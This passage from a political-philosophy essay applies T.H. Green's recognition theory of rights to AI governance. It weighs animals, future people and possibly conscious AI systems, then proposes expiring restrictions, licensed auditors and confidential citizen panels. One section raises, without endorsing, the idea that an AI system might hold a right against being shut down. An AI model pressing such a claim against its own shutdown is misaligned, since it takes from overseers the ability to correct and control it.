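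The two interests don't always conflict. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that developers need large numbers of real users to learn how to make safeguards less restrictive without making them less safe. Widening access in steps can serve both interests, if the organisations that protect the most people get access first and the process stops when there is a leak. But someone has to rank hospitals, banks and waterworks, and those ranked last remain exposed while they wait.

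### Interests with no one to voice them

In section 139 Green denied that a human being and an animal can have claims on each other, because they share no consciousness of a common good. Suppose a frontier model helps poultry companies keep twice as many birds in a shed without spreading disease. The birds may suffer badly, but on Green's view they have no right that anyone could assert for them. People can still recognise a public interest in preventing cruelty, and many legislatures have passed laws against it. But that public interest protects the birds only as far as people care about them, which may not be very far if people want cheap chicken.

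Future people have a better claim under Green's account, because he based the right to life on the capacity to live in a society with others, which they will have. But they can't vote, sue or answer an argument. If a developer lets its models train their successors with little supervision, people in 2100 may have to live with the result, and only people alive now can object on their behalf.

A government can appoint a guardian to represent future people. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't overrule them. But people living in 2100 can't correct a guardian who misunderstands what they want. One guardian might think future people would want faster medical research, while another might think they would want developers to stop before causing irreversible harm.

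AI systems are the most disputed case. Some philosophers think they could have experiences, and therefore interests, while others think this is impossible or very unlikely. To have rights under section 139, a system would have to be conscious of a good it shares with others. A model's output about itself is poor evidence of this, because developers train it on human writing and can train it to claim or deny feelings.

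Green is more generous in section 154, where he observes that people recognise a right to live even in someone whose mental disability seems to rule out taking any part in society. One explanation he suggests is that the line between complete and partial incapacity is too unclear for anyone to safely assume that the right has gone. A defender of AI systems could argue that the line between systems with and without interests is just as unclear.

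The analogy is limited because Green was discussing human beings, whose general capacity for society nobody doubts. A right for AI systems could also conflict with the public's interest in being able to switch them off. A cheap precaution, such as storing a withdrawn model instead of deleting it, is much easier to defend than a right against being shut down. The developer knows its own model best, but it would be a poor guardian because it makes money from the model's work.

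### What an informed public would accept

Many of these problems would disappear if the test required only hypothetical recognition, meaning that informed people would accept the interest on reflection. The engineer could then appeal to what people would think if they knew what the waterworks model could do. The dangers of an internal model would count even if no outsider knew about them, and an opinion a chatbot had planted an hour ago would not count. Hypothetical recognition would help less with Mythos, because informed people could still disagree about who should have access. It would help animals and AI systems only if informed people would care about them.

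But this weaker requirement leads to a dilemma:

1. The recognition that the test requires is either actual or hypothetical.
2. Actual recognition can be slow, ignorant or bought.
3. Nobody can observe what a hypothetical public thinks, so someone has to say what it would accept.
4. Whoever does so can present their own opinion as the public's.
5. So the test either repeats the public's mistakes or lets a self-appointed spokesman overrule the public.

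A campaigner can say that informed people would want every frontier model shut down, while a developer can say that they would want immediate release because they would understand how many lives new medicines could save. Each can dismiss any poll by saying that the respondents didn't know enough.

Clark, who had helped to found Anthropic, described this temptation in 2024. He reminded himself that belonging to a community that imagines a particular future did not make him right about it. He worried that people who think AI will very probably destroy humanity may believe that this justifies anything they do now. Someone who is certain that AI will cure every disease could make the same mistake.

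Green's position lies between the two kinds of recognition. In section 144 he accepts that breaking a law is sometimes best for the public, provided that this view is "not merely" a remote philosopher's opinion but follows from ideas that the people "are able to assimilate". "Merely" implies that the philosopher may be right, and "able" implies that the people need not have accepted his view yet. But in section 143 Green also requires people to show some awareness of the good in what they do and say. A reformer may therefore go beyond current opinion, but must start from something that his neighbours already accept.

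The recognised-interest test rules out a spokesman who appeals to an interest nobody has heard of, but it doesn't determine how far his conclusions may depart from common opinion. Nearly everyone accepts that water should be safe to drink, yet getting from there to the conclusion that they would want a particular model banned takes several disputed steps.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because people can sometimes find out, at least roughly, what an informed public would accept. They can act on a guess for a limited time, ask experts to establish the facts, or show the evidence to some ordinary citizens.

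### Precaution with an expiry date

A legislature can restrict a model because it thinks informed people would agree, and can set the restriction to expire unless later evidence supports it. The sponsors should say at the start what evidence would justify renewal, so they can't change the standard afterwards.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2. In August 2019 it said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the version already published could change this plan. Neither did, and OpenAI released the model in November.

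An expiry date also removes restrictions that no longer work. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost at most about $100,000 in 2019 and would have cost at most $500 by 2024. No government could have kept a model from people once it was that cheap to make.

Even a temporary restriction can be expensive. According to Hyperdimensional, developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A six-month delay could therefore cost a developer most of what a model would have earned, even if the model proved safe.

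Legislators may also renew the restriction out of habit. Congress set some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, but kept several in force, with a short gap, until 2020. Clark called policy a "ratchet" because governments seldom give back power. But if the expiry date is strict and legislators can't agree on whether to renew, the restriction lapses even if the danger is real.

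### Experts who answer to a legislature

Independent experts could inspect internal models and classified tests that the public can't see. The legislature would decide which interest the experts must protect, and the experts would report whether a model threatened it. To keep legislators from suppressing an unwelcome report, the law could let them change the experts' instructions but not the experts' findings.

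Ball's plan for government-licensed private auditors is one way to organise the inspections. In Hyperdimensional he suggested separate bodies for cyberattacks, biological risks and the use of AI to build better AI. He doubted a government agency could pay enough, buy computing power quickly enough or invent new auditing methods. He also thought other countries would trust a private body more than an agency whose positions change with each American administration.

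Ball conceded that such auditors would at first mainly check whether a company was following its own safety plan, but he expected them to learn enough from this to help write better standards. Better standards would not solve the problem Abiri identifies, which is that fair procedures can make private power less arbitrary but can't give it a political community's authorisation. A licence from an elected government would supply some of that authorisation, and regular reports to a legislature would supply more.

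Expert bodies also cost money, and their staff may hope to work for the developers they inspect, as Karpf feared with Amodei's evaluators. Experts can all be wrong, and when they disagree, as they did about GPT-2, the legislature has to decide which of them to believe. Even when they agree about the danger, their agreement is not public recognition. They can say that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone build a weapon, but not whether the public should accept that chance to get better medicines.

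### Citizens who see the evidence

A panel of citizens chosen by lot could consider whether to accept the risk. Unlike members of an ordinary citizens' assembly, they would have privileged access to evidence, including internal test results, under a duty of confidentiality. They would question the developer and its critics, then publish a verdict with reasons. This is the most direct answer to the dilemma, because people who have seen the evidence would make the judgement, rather than a spokesman guessing what informed people would think. Courts already let jurors hear evidence that the public can't, for instance in trials involving state secrets.

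However, a small panel gives only a rough estimate of public support. If 39 of 60 members (65%) support a restriction, the usual margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so support among all citizens who had gone through the same process could be as low as 53%. A larger panel would be more precise, but it would cost more and make leaks more likely.

The findings of Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest a risk in running a panel. If people respond to the number of claims they hear, the side that submits the most material has an advantage, especially if it uses AI to write that material. The organisers could give both sides the same amount of space and have someone check every claim before members read it. The checking would take weeks, and whoever chose the fact-checkers would have considerable influence over the result.

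Secrecy creates the hardest problem. Suppose a panel of 60 citizens reads classified tests and decides that the government should block a popular model. To everyone else, the panelists are strangers who can't fully explain why they changed their minds, and they may seem as remote as Green's philosopher. Their verdict is evidence of what people would accept if they were informed, but general recognition still depends on whether other citizens trust the panel.

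For an internal model like those that worried the employees in November, a legislature could use all three methods. Inspectors could examine the model within days, a temporary limit could keep the company from expanding its use for 90 days, and a panel could hear the evidence in that time. But the inspectors would need a legal right to enter, and the panel a legal right to the documents. The legislature would have to grant those rights before the emergency, with the support of a public that had not yet seen the evidence.
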